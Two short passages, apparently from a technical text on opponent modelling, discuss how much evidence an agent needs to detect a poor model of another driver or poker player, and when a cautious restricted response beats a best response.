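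Short encounters are harder because they often provide too little evidence for any method to detect a poor fit. Even an ideal test, given the driver's true rate of giving way, would need about 15 observations on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the polite type if that rate is 60%, and about 104 if it is 80%. A car that meets another driver once gets only a handful. Li and Huang found the same limit in a larger version of Leduc hold'em, where short matches often ended before their agent had confirmed any deviation. The agent stayed within its risk budget but had little to exploit. In a single encounter, the default behaviour has to be safe, because an alarm will usually come too late.

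A cautious response also earns less when the model is right, and how much less depends on the opponent. Suppose an ego agent has a model of one of the poker programs in the table, and that if the model is wrong, the opponent is equally likely to be any of the other seven. If the model is of A60, a very weak program, the best response has higher expected winnings than the restricted response once the model has a 23% chance of being right, because the best response wins so much against A60. For PsOpti4, the chance has to be 80%. These break-even points assume that nobody is trying to exploit the ego agent. Against an opponent who might be feigning weakness, the worst case matters more than the average, and the restricted response is the better choice.
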